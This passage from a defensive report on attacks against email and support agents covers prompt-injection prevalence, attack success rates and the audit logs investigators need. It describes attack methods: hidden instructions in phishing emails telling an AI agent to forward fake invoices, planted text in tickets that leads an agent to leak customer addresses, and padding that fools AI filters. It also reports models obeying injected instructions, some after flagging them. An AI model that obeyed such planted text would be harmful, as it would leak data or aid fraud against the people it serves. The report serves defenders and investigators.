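which is everything that any agent on the team can do, limited to what that user is allowed to do. In Costello's test the first agent could only read and summarise tickets, but its team could edit them and the user was an administrator, so the limit excluded almost nothing. If someone with no right to read the confidential ticket had asked for the same categorisation, the copy should have failed. AppOmni's advice works on the first part of the formula: put agents with strong tools on separate teams, and require a person to approve what those tools do. AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of behaviour, so it has an interest in the problem, but its advice on teams and approval uses only ServiceNow's own settings.

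### When an intruder already controls an employee's computer

In October 2026, an intruder used an internal AI tool at Binance from an employee's computer. The incident was a takeover rather than an attack through a planted message.

*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) relays the account Binance published on 3 November. In September, according to that account, a fake recruiter persuaded a software engineer to download a coding assignment containing malicious software onto a work computer. On 20 October the attacker used that computer to access the AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of two engineers who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. Nine days later the attacker stole about $6.3 billion.

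The AI tool helped the intruder get from the first computer to the next two, but the whole sum should not be attributed to it. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) explains that for the theft itself the attacker used one wallet engineer's computer, credentials stolen from the other and a malicious script. Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne explains what the tool was for, what permissions it had or how it gave access to other people's machines, so it may not have been an agent in the full sense. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that too many people or computers could use it.

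Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the other steps were all familiar and that none needed a model. He also called the Binance hack the first large incident to raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI. He overlooks the Instagram incident, unless he meant only tools for a company's own staff.

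In such a case, the useful evidence is on the employee's computer and in any requests to the tool that the employee does not remember making. The tool's history would show requests from a genuine employee's account, and searching the inbox for planted text would be a waste of time.

### How the list compares with two published schemes

Security teams often have to report incidents in the terms of a published scheme. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which is sorted by the kind of weakness or failure in the system. MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the vulnerability catalogue mentioned above, also maintains ATLAS, a collection of methods for attacking AI systems. These are sorted by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each step, which MITRE calls a tactic. Neither scheme sorts by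 what happens to the victim, so the harms in this section match their categories only approximately.

| Harm | Nearest OWASP entries | Nearest ATLAS tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Private data sent out | Agent Goal Hijack; Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Exfiltration |
| Accounts taken over | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Initial Access; Privilege Escalation |
| Messages or payments under a trusted name | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | Impact |
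| Tickets, records or access rights changed | Tool Misuse and Exploitation; Identity and Privilege Abuse | Privilege Escalation; Impact |
| False summaries | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Defense Evasion |
| Deletion and disruption | Tool Misuse and Exploitation; Cascading Failures | Impact |
| Lasting or spreading effects | Memory and Context Poisoning; Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Persistence |

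OWASP's list is awkward for counting incidents because its Agent Goal Hijack entry covers almost any attack by planted message, whether the agent then leaks a file or deletes one. Reddy and Gujral had a related problem matching EchoLeak to OWASP's older list for language-model applications, because the steps of that one attack fell under five entries. The newer list's entry on communication between agents is also a poor match for the ServiceNow ticket attack. It mainly concerns forged or altered messages, whereas ServiceNow's agents exchanged genuine messages through a feature that worked as designed.

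ATLAS is better for describing the order of events, but one incident will usually involve several tactics, and the Impact tactic covers everything from a false refund to the loss of a whole database. ATLAS also adds little where the attacker used no technique specific to AI. The Instagram attackers simply lied, and the Binance intruder moved from one computer to another, which MITRE already covers in ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary hacking methods. An incident report can avoid most of these problems by stating the harm first, then using OWASP's terms for the weakness and ATLAS's for the attacker's steps.

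### One support agent, permission by permission

A hypothetical online shop has a support agent that answers anyone who writes in. The agent has seven permissions, each granted for a good reason.

| Permission | What an attacker could do with it | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read incoming tickets | Plant instructions for the agent to read | None alone, but it gives the attacker a way in |
| Look up any customer's record and orders | Bring a stranger's address and purchases into the conversation | Private data sent out, once the agent can also reply |
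| Reply by email from the shop's address | Receive that data, or send other customers a false notice | Private data sent out; messages under a trusted name |
| Change a customer's email address | Redirect the customer's password resets | Accounts taken over; records changed |
| Refund up to £40 without approval | Collect refunds for goods that arrived safely | Payments under a trusted name |
| Summarise and close tickets | Make a complaint look trivial, or close the whole queue | False summaries; disruption |
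| Save notes for the next conversation | Leave an instruction that the agent will read again | Lasting effects |

The permissions are more dangerous together than separately. Looking up a record does no harm while the result stays in the model's input, and sending a reply does little harm if the agent knows nothing private. An agent that can do both can send one customer's address to another. If the shop removes the permission to change email addresses, it closes the easiest route to an account takeover, but the agent can still leak customers' information.

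The limit on refunds applies to each refund separately, so it doesn't cap the total loss. Someone who gets the agent to approve 250 refunds of £40 overnight has cost the shop £10,000. A further limit of £500 a day across all customers would stop the agent after 12 such refunds, worth £480. If refunds can go only to the card that paid for the order, a stranger gains nothing from them, though a dishonest customer still might.

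The shop could also change the lookup tool so that it returns only the logged-in customer's record. An outsider who writes to the agent could then obtain no one else's data, however persuasive the message. This protection fails when an employee asks the same agent to summarise the day's tickets. The agent then has the employee's permissions, which cover every customer, and one of the tickets it reads may be the outsider's. The Atlassian demonstration worked this way, and the attacker needed only to open a ticket and wait for an engineer to process it.

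## How often attacks are tried and how often they succeed

The risk that an outsider misuses an agent depends on how many attacks reach it and what share of them succeed. Attack counts come from scans of the public web and from companies that filter email, while success rates come mostly from the laboratories that build the models. None of these sources measures both on the same working agent, so any estimate has to combine numbers from different systems.

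### Planted instructions on web pages

The largest count is of instructions planted on websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Its main source was about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches, which were then checked. Only 43% were real, leaving 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. The rest were harmless text, such as tutorials on prompt injection. Most matches in Google's own scan were also teaching material. An unchecked count of matches can therefore be more than double the true number.

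The confirmed cases amount to about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts. These figures are lower bounds, because a search for known phrases misses injections worded differently, including those that read like routine office correspondence.

Two more search services, which index internet-connected servers, brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by apparent aim, and some fell under more than one.

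| Apparent aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or corrupt its output | 8,894 |
| Stop it reusing personal details or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Make a visiting bot reveal itself | 3,096 |
| Override its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Attempts to steal data made up less than 0.1% of the total. Another 157 instructions, counted in the first row, tried to make the AI system run commands, some destructive. Both kinds mainly targeted customer-support agents, which are more likely than a search engine's crawler to have access to customer data and internal systems.

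These numbers are a poor guide to what arrives in a mailbox or support queue. Website operators wrote about 81% of the Common Crawl instructions, often to keep AI companies from copying their pages, and they have no reason to email such text to anyone. The closest match to a hostile ticket is an instruction that a visitor leaves in a comment on somebody else's site, and only 220 of the instructions, under 2%, were of this kind.

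Google's scan covered 2 to 3 billion pages a month and left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google as reporting that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and few used the advanced methods that researchers publish.

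### What email security firms find

Most of the prompt injection that email security firms report is aimed at their own products. Bertiger and Wescott, of the email security company Sublime Security, described the usual pattern in a post that IT Brew dates to 5 May 2026. A criminal adds a long stretch of harmless text, hidden from the recipient, to an ordinary phishing email, hoping that an AI filter will weigh this text and let the message through. In one example the text came from a sportswear company's newsletter, and in another from a romance novel. A filter that makes this mistake delivers a phishing email, but it doesn't send mail or change an account for the attacker.

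Bertiger and Wescott called attacks on agents that manage a mailbox "mostly proof of concept" and expected few until such agents become common. They said the injections that make headlines, in which text orders a model to break its rules, make up less than 1%, apparently of all the injections they see. In *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, written for the same company in June, Scholten and Filar (2026) reported that attacks on AI security tools made up almost all the prompt injection the company was finding.

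Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a product page, uses "indirect" for attacks that fool a filter and "direct" for attacks that make an agent act. Both are normally called indirect injection, so comparing these counts with others can be misleading.

Some very large numbers in the press also concern filters. OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (2026) reports that Barracuda, another email security company, found more than a million phishing emails padded with hidden harmless text. Microsoft (2026) looked for attacks on AI models by searching for a type of invisible character that prompt-injection researchers had made well known. Matches jumped from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to over 1.3 million the next day, according to The News International's *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection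 trick* (2026). The senders were using the characters to stop ordinary spam filters from recognising suspicious words, so the sixty-fold rise in matches was not a rise in attacks on agents.

In October 2026, two firms described campaigns aimed at people's AI assistants. Sublime saw the first on 22 October and published its findings four days later. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails with invoices for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The emails went mostly to financial controllers, the staff who oversee a company's accounts. To persuade human readers, they included a forged earlier conversation, used the names of the target's own founders or chief executives, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. They also contained a hidden instruction for any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the email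 and invoice to an address that looked like the company's accounts-payable department.

The request was only to forward an invoice to accounts payable, a normal office task that did not require the agent to pay anybody or reveal a secret. If the agent complied, the payments staff would receive the invoice from a colleague's real account, which would make a false bill more believable.

Sublime tried the email on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some repeated it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. Only the last group clearly protected the user. The models that did not mention the text may have ignored the instruction or never received it, and their summaries do not show which. Trent's account does not identify a victim or an agent that forwarded an invoice, so the campaign counts here as an attempt.

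*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Barracuda report, published on 7 October, about an email that came from a public-sector domain and looked like internal correspondence. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human and hidden instructions for the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary could present it as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also listed what it called real-world examples, including an invoice email meant to make an assistant add a false "priority action" about a supplier's bank details, but gave no numbers and identified no victims.

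Sublime and Barracuda both sell protection against these attacks, and Sublime published an announcement about stopping prompt injection in email on 21 October, the day before it saw the invoice campaign. The firms inspect a great deal of mail and are well placed to find such emails, so their commercial interest is no reason to doubt that the emails exist. But it does make it more important to know how common the attacks are among the messages they scan. A rate such as "12 in every 10 million messages scanned" would let an organisation estimate its own exposure, and neither firm has given one for attacks on agents. In May and June, however, Sublime played down the threat to mailbox agents, against its commercial interest.

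### How laboratories measure success

Laboratories measure an attack success rate by giving an agent a set of tasks, planting hostile text in what it reads, and checking whether the agent does what the attacker wanted. Each combination of a task and an attacker's goal is a scenario. The rate can be either the share of all attempts that worked or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The second figure is always at least as high as the first, and often many times higher, but journalists don't always make clear which one they are quoting.

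Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, reports four such tests. One uses a benchmark built by the security company Gray Swan with the British and American government AI institutes and several model developers. Contestants wrote attacks for 28 scenarios in which an agent could be led to leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment. The organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. An attacker given 15 tries with these attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

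In the other three tests, the attacks were tailored more closely to the scenarios. Two used Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had practised on the same scenarios. In the browser test, professional testers wrote the attacks, and Anthropic picked web environments where the agent was certain to see them. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned at length before acting.

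| Test | Scenarios | Tries in each | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 28 | up to 15 | 0.5% | 0.2% | not reported |
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Operating a computer screen | 14 | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Browsing | 129 | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |

The rate for Opus 4.8 varies about sixtyfold between the first and last rows. VentureBeat noted a similar spread when the model came out. The claim that "Opus 4.8 resists 99.5% of attacks" would be correct for one test but badly wrong for another.

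The ranking of models also changes from test to test. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 tries 5.9% of the time, but better in the browser, where only 0.93% of tries worked. The ranking also reverses within OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. In Anthropic's results, attackers succeeded within 15 tries 20.0% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, and 43.9% of the time against Luna. In OpenAI's own test of instructions planted in outside content, Luna had the lowest rate of the three versions, 2.94%, and Sol the highest, 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The two companies' results could both be correct, because different attacks exploit different weaknesses and each rate depends on the set of attacks used as well as the model.

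Anthropic is also an interested party in its comparison with competitors. The method partly disadvantages its own models, because it tested them without extra safeguards, while the rival models ran on public services that may have had some. Of the rivals, Meta's Muse Spark did best, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 tries. Anthropic warned that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not comparable, because contestants had developed the attacks against that model.

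The zero in the browser row led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The result is impressive, but it covers 129 scenarios. If those were a random sample of all browsing tasks, seeing no failures would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. The result also relies on the safeguards in Anthropic's "auto mode", which checks incoming content for injections and separately blocks dangerous tool calls. A company that builds its own support agent on Opus 5 gets the model but would have to supply equivalent checks itself.

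Tests of this kind give the attacker advantages that most real attackers lack. Anthropic notes that its attackers could practise on the test scenarios and try many times, whereas a criminal usually doesn't know how the target's agent is set up and risks detection with each new message. Khodayari and colleagues tested the cruder instructions that people really plant, using 100 from their web scan. They had 13 models summarise the pages, presented in four formats, for 5,200 runs in all. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of runs and commercial closed models in 0.6%.

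The rate was 3.9% when software had reduced the page to plain text and 1.1% when the model received the page's code, which contains clues that a passage is hidden from human readers. An email agent may face the same problem if its software removes a message's formatting but keeps the hidden words. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and obeyed it anyway, so a warning in an agent's output does not prove that the attack failed.

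### What repeated tries do to the odds

An attacker who fails once can send another message. If each try works with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries works is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because (1 − p)^n is the chance that all of them fail. With p = 3.1%, the single-try rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's results, 15 tries would succeed 1 − 0.969^15 = 37.6% of the time. The measured figure was 20.0%. The formula overshoots for other models as well, and by more as the tries add up. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat.

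| Model and test | One try | Tries | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
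| Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

For Opus 4.6, independent tries would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt. The attacker needed up to 200 to get there.

The gap arises because attacks succeed more often in some scenarios than in others. Suppose an attack always succeeds on two tasks out of ten and never on the other eight. The average success rate is then 20%, whether the attacker tries once or a thousand times. Real scenarios fall between always and never. If scenario i has a single-try success rate p_i, the chance of success within n tries is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^n over all scenarios. For n > 1, this is lower than 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the average single-try rate, unless every p_i is the same.

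In Opus 5's computer-screen test, the attacker made 2,800 tries, of which 0.54%, or about 15, worked. All the successes came from one of the 14 scenarios, in which roughly 1 try in 13 worked. In each of the other 13, all 200 tries failed. If every try had independently had the same 0.54% chance of working, about two thirds of the scenarios would have had at least one success.

The Opus 4.6 figures fit the same explanation. If that test also had 14 scenarios, as Anthropic's later one did, then 78.6% means that at least one attempt succeeded in 11 scenarios and every attempt failed in the other 3. VentureBeat reports 57.1% with safeguards on, which would be 8 of 14. In a coding test, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without safeguards.

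The 17.8% and 78.6% figures are averages across scenarios, so neither is the risk for any particular organisation. An organisation that runs one agent on one kind of task is comparable to a single scenario. Its agent may resist every attempt, or one malicious message in three may succeed, and the organisation cannot tell which from a published average. Likewise, 200 failed attempts in someone else's test do not make the next attempt on its own agent less likely to work.

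An attacker can also send one message to many agents instead of repeatedly targeting one. At a single-try success rate of 0.2%, a message that reaches 10,000 agents should succeed against 20 of them on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But if all 10,000 run the same product with the same settings, the attack may fail against nearly all of them or succeed against nearly all of them. A flaw in a widely used product is therefore more dangerous than its average success rate suggests.

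### From a test to a particular agent

A laboratory tests a model with tools it has chosen itself. A deployer uses different tools, instructions and permissions, each of which can raise or lower the risk. The invoice fraudsters could not have used an agent that was unable to forward mail, even if their messages had completely deceived it. Anthropic's card gives no separate rate for email or support agents. Contests such as LLMail-Inject, in which entrants attacked a simulated email assistant, are closer to a deployer's conditions, but they also used a different mailbox from the deployer's.

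The tests also leave out some kinds of misuse. They measure attacks that use planted instructions, so an agent with a 0% attack success rate could still be vulnerable to impersonation of the kind that succeeded at Instagram. The Gray Swan scenarios concentrate on irreversible harmful actions, so a false summary that misleads a human reader might not count as a successful attack.

Attack success rates can also vary with the model version. Anthropic repeated its injection tests for Mythos 5.1, whose system card came out in September. A vendor may switch the model inside its product without the deployer noticing, so someone judging an incident needs the test results for the version that was running when it happened.

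The online shop described earlier can still use these figures for a rough calculation. If it receives 2,000 tickets a month and one in a thousand contains instructions for its agent, it faces 24 attacks a year. The formula gives a 4.7% chance that at least one succeeds during the year at a single-try rate of 0.2%, and a 53% chance at 3.1%. With ten times as many attacks, the chance is 38% even at the lower rate. These results are probably too high for an average shop because successes cluster, but a shop with an unlucky configuration could face a much higher risk.

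The one-in-a-thousand rate is the weakest number in the calculation. It is invented, because nobody has published a rate for support tickets. The shop could estimate its own rate by searching a few months of old tickets for instructions addressed to an AI system. Someone would have to read the matches, because more than half of those in the web scan were false alarms.

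## Which records to keep so that an incident can be investigated

An investigator who suspects that an agent acted for the wrong person has to find out who made the request, what the agent read, which tools it called, whose authority it used, what left the organisation and who approved it. The answers have to come from records made at the time. Asking the agent afterwards why it sent an email is little use, because the model has no memory of the earlier run beyond what somebody saved and will produce a new, plausible explanation.

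| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who made the request? | The account, how the system checked the person's identity, the device and connection, and the words of the request |
| What did the agent read? | Every message, ticket, file and saved note that reached the model |
| Which tool calls did it make? | The tool, its arguments (the values passed to it), the result and the time |
| Whose authority did it use? | The account whose permissions applied, what they allowed, and an identifier for the access token, but never the token itself |
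| What left the organisation? | Recipients, text, attachments and links, and any request to an outside web address |
| Who approved it? | The person, the time and what the approval screen showed, or the setting that allowed the action without approval |

The list includes outside web requests because EchoLeak took data out of Copilot without sending an email. The record also needs the model version, the deployer's instructions and the agent's settings, since any of these may have changed by the time somebody investigates.

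Two other records are worth keeping but easy to overlook. The first is the raw message as received, including its headers, attachments and any text hidden from human readers. Help-desk software often drops some of this when it converts an email into a ticket, and a screenshot shows only what a person could see. The second is the text that reached the model, since the conversion can affect whether an attack works, as Khodayari and colleagues found with web pages.

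The other is a single identifier that links the request, the content the agent read and the action it took. The software around the model can create one when a run starts, attach it to every tool call and pass it to the connected systems to record in their own logs. Without it, an investigator has to match entries by time. That may work when a person uses an agent twice a day, but not when a support agent handles several tickets at once.

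### One ticket, traced

Dana, an employee of the hypothetical online shop, has an agent that can read tickets, look up customers and send email from Dana's account. A stranger's ticket contains planted instructions. The agent's run has the identifier R7.

| Time | What happened | Full trace | Mail server's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | A stranger's email opens ticket 4127 | Original saved as M1 | M1 received |
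| 09:14:05 | Dana asks the agent to summarise new tickets | R7 starts, requested by Dana | No entry |
| 09:14:08 | The agent reads the ticket | R7, call 1: read ticket 4127, returned M1 | No entry |
| 09:14:11 | The agent looks up another customer | R7, call 2: look up customer 882, returned home address | No entry |
| 09:14:15 | The agent emails the address to the stranger | R7, call 3: send M2 with Dana's permissions, no approval | M2 sent from Dana's account |
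| 09:16:40 | Dana answers a different customer | No entry | M3 sent from Dana's account |

In the mail server's log, M2 and M3 are the same kind of event. Someone with only that log could reasonably conclude that Dana had leaked a customer's address, and Dana could not show otherwise. The full trace shows that M2 occurred during a run that Dana had started for another purpose, just after the agent read a stranger's message. To establish whether the message caused the leak, the investigator would then compare M1 with the arguments of calls 2 and 3. If the customer and the recipient appear in M1 but not in Dana's request, that is strong evidence that it did.

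Some mail logs also record the type of client behind an event. Google's *Schema for Gmail logs in BigQuery* includes this information, distinguishing clients such as a web browser, a phone app or an API (an interface for other software). If Dana always writes in a browser and M2 came through the API, that is a hint that an agent sent it. But many ordinary programs also use the API, and an agent that operates Dana's browser would probably look like Dana in the log.

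### Recording runs with OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Each step produces a record called a span, with a start time, an end time, a status and the identifier of the step that caused it. Spans from one run share a trace identifier, so an investigator can rebuild the run as a tree. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents define standard names for the main steps (running an agent, calling a model, executing a tool) and for details such as the conversation identifier and the tool's name.

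The conventions also have fields for message text, tool arguments and tool results, but treat them as opt-in because they can contain sensitive information. A company can therefore follow the conventions and still lack the data that matters most after an attack. Engineers commonly keep only a sample of traces to save money. This is fine for finding slow steps, but if a company keeps 10% of runs at random, it has a 90% chance of losing the one run in which a hostile email succeeded.

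Step names and statuses are not enough to investigate an incident, as an example from Salesforce shows. *Agent Platform Tracing* (Scott, 2026) describes an agent action that failed although the automated procedure underneath it had finished with the status "OK". The name of one step suggested that it created a record, but its detailed fields showed that it had searched for an account and found nothing. An investigator with only the names would have looked for a record that was never created.

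### What the main platforms record

When someone uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft automatically creates an audit record if the organisation has auditing turned on. The record lists the user, the time, the application, and each file or email that Copilot accessed, and shows whether Copilot read, created or modified it. It can also include the model's name and version. A separate flag marks items in which Microsoft detected prompt injection. Investigators can use this flag to search faster, but an unflagged item may still contain an attack that the detector missed.

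The audit record identifies prompts and responses by number but omits their text. Microsoft keeps the text in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Compliance staff can search this folder with eDiscovery tools, which are used to find evidence in legal cases. An investigator needs access to both the audit record and the folder.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents, has more gaps. Microsoft excludes some channels from its logging and lets administrators set the retention of conversation text to zero days. Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) adds that the usual interaction record requires a signed-in user, so anonymous conversations don't generate one. That is a serious omission for a support agent whose users cannot log in. Customers can also send an agent's messages and responses to Application Insights, a separate logging service,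 but Sayali-MSFT (2026) explained on Microsoft's support forum that they will not see the intermediate searches there, or the sources the agent found and discarded.

Google's product for building agents is Workspace Studio, which calls each automated task a flow. According to Google's *Workspace Studio log events*, when a flow acts in a Google service, that service's log lists the flow's owner as the actor, which is Dana's problem. Studio's own log records an identifier for each run, the steps it took and whether the user approved an action. The approval field shows "True" or stays blank, so an investigator cannot tell from a blank whether the agent asked for approval.

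Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (August 2026) says that Gmail and Drive records will include the flow's identifier and owner, at first only for newly created flows. An organisation could recreate its older flows to get these details in their records. The announcement doesn't mention an identifier for each run, so investigators may still have to match records to runs by time when a flow runs every few seconds.

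Google's Gemini assistant also has its own log. Its attributes, listed in Google's *Gemini for Workspace log events*, include the user, action, application and time, but not the prompt text. Gmail also logs an event when Gemini reads a message for a user, a change announced in Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* in September 2025. In June, Google (2026) extended the retention rules and legal holds in its Vault archive to conversations in the Gemini app. A hold keeps a conversation even if the user deletes it. The change did not cover Gemini features inside Gmail or Docs, where much of the work with email happens.

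Salesforce's Agentforce comes closest to a joined record. One set of traces covers the conversation, another covers the model calls and back-end actions, and the two share a trace identifier. But a customer has to switch on the back-end tracing, and Scott warns that it does not fill in earlier activity, so a company that enables it after an incident gets no back-end traces of it. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a tool that copies full traces elsewhere, one session per request, but only for sessions that began in the previous 72 hours. A company that wants its own copies should therefore make them continuously. The limit applies to the export tool and does not mean that Salesforce deletes the data after three days.

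Zendesk's ticket history shows who made each update, the channel it came through and what changed. ServiceNow's shows the old value, the new value and the user, but only for tables where the customer has turned on auditing. These histories help staff reverse a change, but they do not show what an agent read before making it. In AppOmni's ticket attack on ServiceNow, the agents worked with an administrator's permissions, so the history alone would probably have pointed to the administrator. Customers of either product therefore also need the agent's run records, and should check how long those records are kept under their contract.

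### How long the records last

Microsoft and Google publish these default periods.

| Records | Default | Can the customer extend it? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Copilot audit records | 180 days | Yes, up to 10 years with extra licences |
| Microsoft: mail, file and login audit records for users with an E5 (top-tier) licence | 1 year | Yes, up to 10 years with an add-on |
| Google: Gmail, Gemini and Workspace Studio log events | 6 months | No |
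| Google: email log search | 30 days | No |

Because these retention periods differ, an E5 customer of Microsoft investigating an incident nine months later may still have a record that an email went out, but no record of the Copilot session behind it. The periods are also short compared with how long flaws stay open. A customer with 180 days of records who began searching when Microsoft announced EchoLeak in June 2025 could look back only to December 2024, and nobody has published when the flaw first appeared.

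Microsoft sets how long each record will be kept when it enters the log, so extending the retention period during an incident does not preserve existing records for longer. Anyone who suspects an incident should therefore export the relevant logs at once. Google's customers have to export logs to keep them for more than six months. The standard export stops at 100,000 rows, so a large organisation may need a continuous feed.

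### Copilot file accesses that left no entry

A record can be incomplete even within its retention period. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes read a file and returned its contents without the access appearing in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that Korman found the gap while testing a product that relied on the log, and that accesses could go unlogged by accident as well as on purpose.

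Korman reported it to Microsoft, which changed Copilot's behaviour within a week and scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Microsoft rated the flaw "important", its second-highest grade, but did not list it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, on the grounds that customers had nothing to install and the flaw was not "critical". On 14 August it told Korman it had no plans to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes an independent test after the fix, in which the audit record did list the files.

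The problem was at least a year old by then. Michael Bargury of Zenity had described it at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise's *AI assistant*. heise thought attackers had probably adopted the technique since, but named no case. Pistachio extrapolated from Korman's tests to argue that any organisation with Copilot licences probably had an incomplete log. Microsoft has not published a figure that would confirm or correct this claim.

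An entry in the Copilot record from before 18 August 2025 is still good evidence that Copilot opened a file, but investigators can't conclude from a missing entry that it didn't. SharePoint's ordinary access log won't show the missing accesses, because Copilot's file accesses appear only in the Copilot record. The saved text of the conversation might show them, since a summary of a document shows that Copilot had read it.

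Under the 180-day default, the last affected records expired in February 2026. The gap now matters mostly for organisations that kept their logs longer, and for closed cases. A company that told customers in 2025 that nobody had reached their files through Copilot had too little evidence if it relied only on the absence of log entries. A later section covers other methods for estimating the harm when records are missing.

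In late August 2025 Datadog found a second fault. Copilot Studio was not recording four kinds of administrative change (to an agent's authentication, logging, sharing and publication), although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. Microsoft fixed all four by October. In November Datadog found that two of the four were again going unrecorded, and in March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells log monitoring, but any customer can repeat its test by making a known change, waiting a day and looking for the entry. Repeating the test monthly and after each product update would also have a fair chance of catching a fault like the one Korman found.

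### The privacy cost

A complete trace of an email agent duplicates much of the mailbox. It contains messages from people who never dealt with the agent, and may contain medical details, legal advice and password reset links. A thief who could read the traces of every employee's agent could get this material without attacking any of the agents. Full records also create a legal risk. Office 365 for IT Pros passes on a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if logs show Copilot opened certain files, even briefly, an opponent in a lawsuit may demand those files.

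The sensible compromise is to store content separately from the facts about it. Identifiers, times, tool names, recipients and approvals reveal much less than message text, so an organisation can keep them for a year or more. It can encrypt raw messages, tool arguments and results, and delete them sooner. Software should remove passwords, login codes and access tokens before saving anything. Few people should be able to open the content, and the system should record who opens it each time and why. Google's security investigation tool, for example, lets administrators turn off content viewing and require a justification for actions.

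Deleting content early can destroy evidence. In an incident like Instagram's, which went undiscovered for 45 days, a company that kept content for 30 days would have lost everything from the first two weeks, including the earliest attacks, which often show best how an attacker started. Keeping content for 90 days would have covered the whole period at Instagram but not the four months of EchoLeak. Whatever period an organisation chooses, it needs a way to suspend deletion for the affected accounts as soon as it suspects an incident. In Microsoft's products, a legal hold on a mailbox does this for Copilot conversations.

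### What the law requires

No single rule sets a retention period for all email and support agents. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets an organisation keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for a stated purpose. Investigating security incidents is a legitimate purpose, but possible future use is a poor justification for keeping every customer's messages for ten years. Some public bodies also have a minimum retention period. Tenable's *CISA SCuBA M365 Defender v1.5.0.audit* reproduces guidance telling US federal agencies to keep audit logs for at least a year, under a memorandum from the White House budget office. This minimum does not bind private companies, but they can use it as a benchmark.

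The EU AI Act's logging rules apply only to high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers (the companies that supply the systems) and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. An agent that answers questions about parcels is not normally high-risk, but one that screens job applicants or assesses a person's creditworthiness usually is, even if it works through an ordinary inbox.

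These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and credit. A deployer should therefore check the Act's current text for the date that applies to its system. Six calendar months is always at least 181 days, so a deployer that keeps logs for a default 180 days would delete them slightly too early to meet the rule.

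## Detecting manipulation in messages and in the agent's actions

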